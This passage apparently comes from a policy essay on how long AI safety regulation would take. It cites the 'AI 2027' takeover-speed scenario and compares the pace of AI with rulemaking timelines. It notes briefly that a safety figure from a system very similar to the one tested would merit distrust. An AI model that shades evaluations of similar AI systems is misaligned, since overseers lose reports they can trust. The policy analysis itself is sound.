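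Some forecasters expect AI to advance on timescales shorter than most of these ranges. "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI overtaking the best human AI researchers in 2027. The group has since revised its timelines.

If AI does develop that fast, probably only duties to test and report, of the four, will be in regular use when such systems arrive. Those systems might also help define what to measure, which would make the longer ranges too long. But a court would have reason to distrust a safety figure from a system very similar to the one being tested, and governments would still have to consult and legislate. Agreeing on the dissolution test and issuing the American radiation rule took 35 months in total, so a government that started the same two jobs now and did them one after the other would finish in late 2029.
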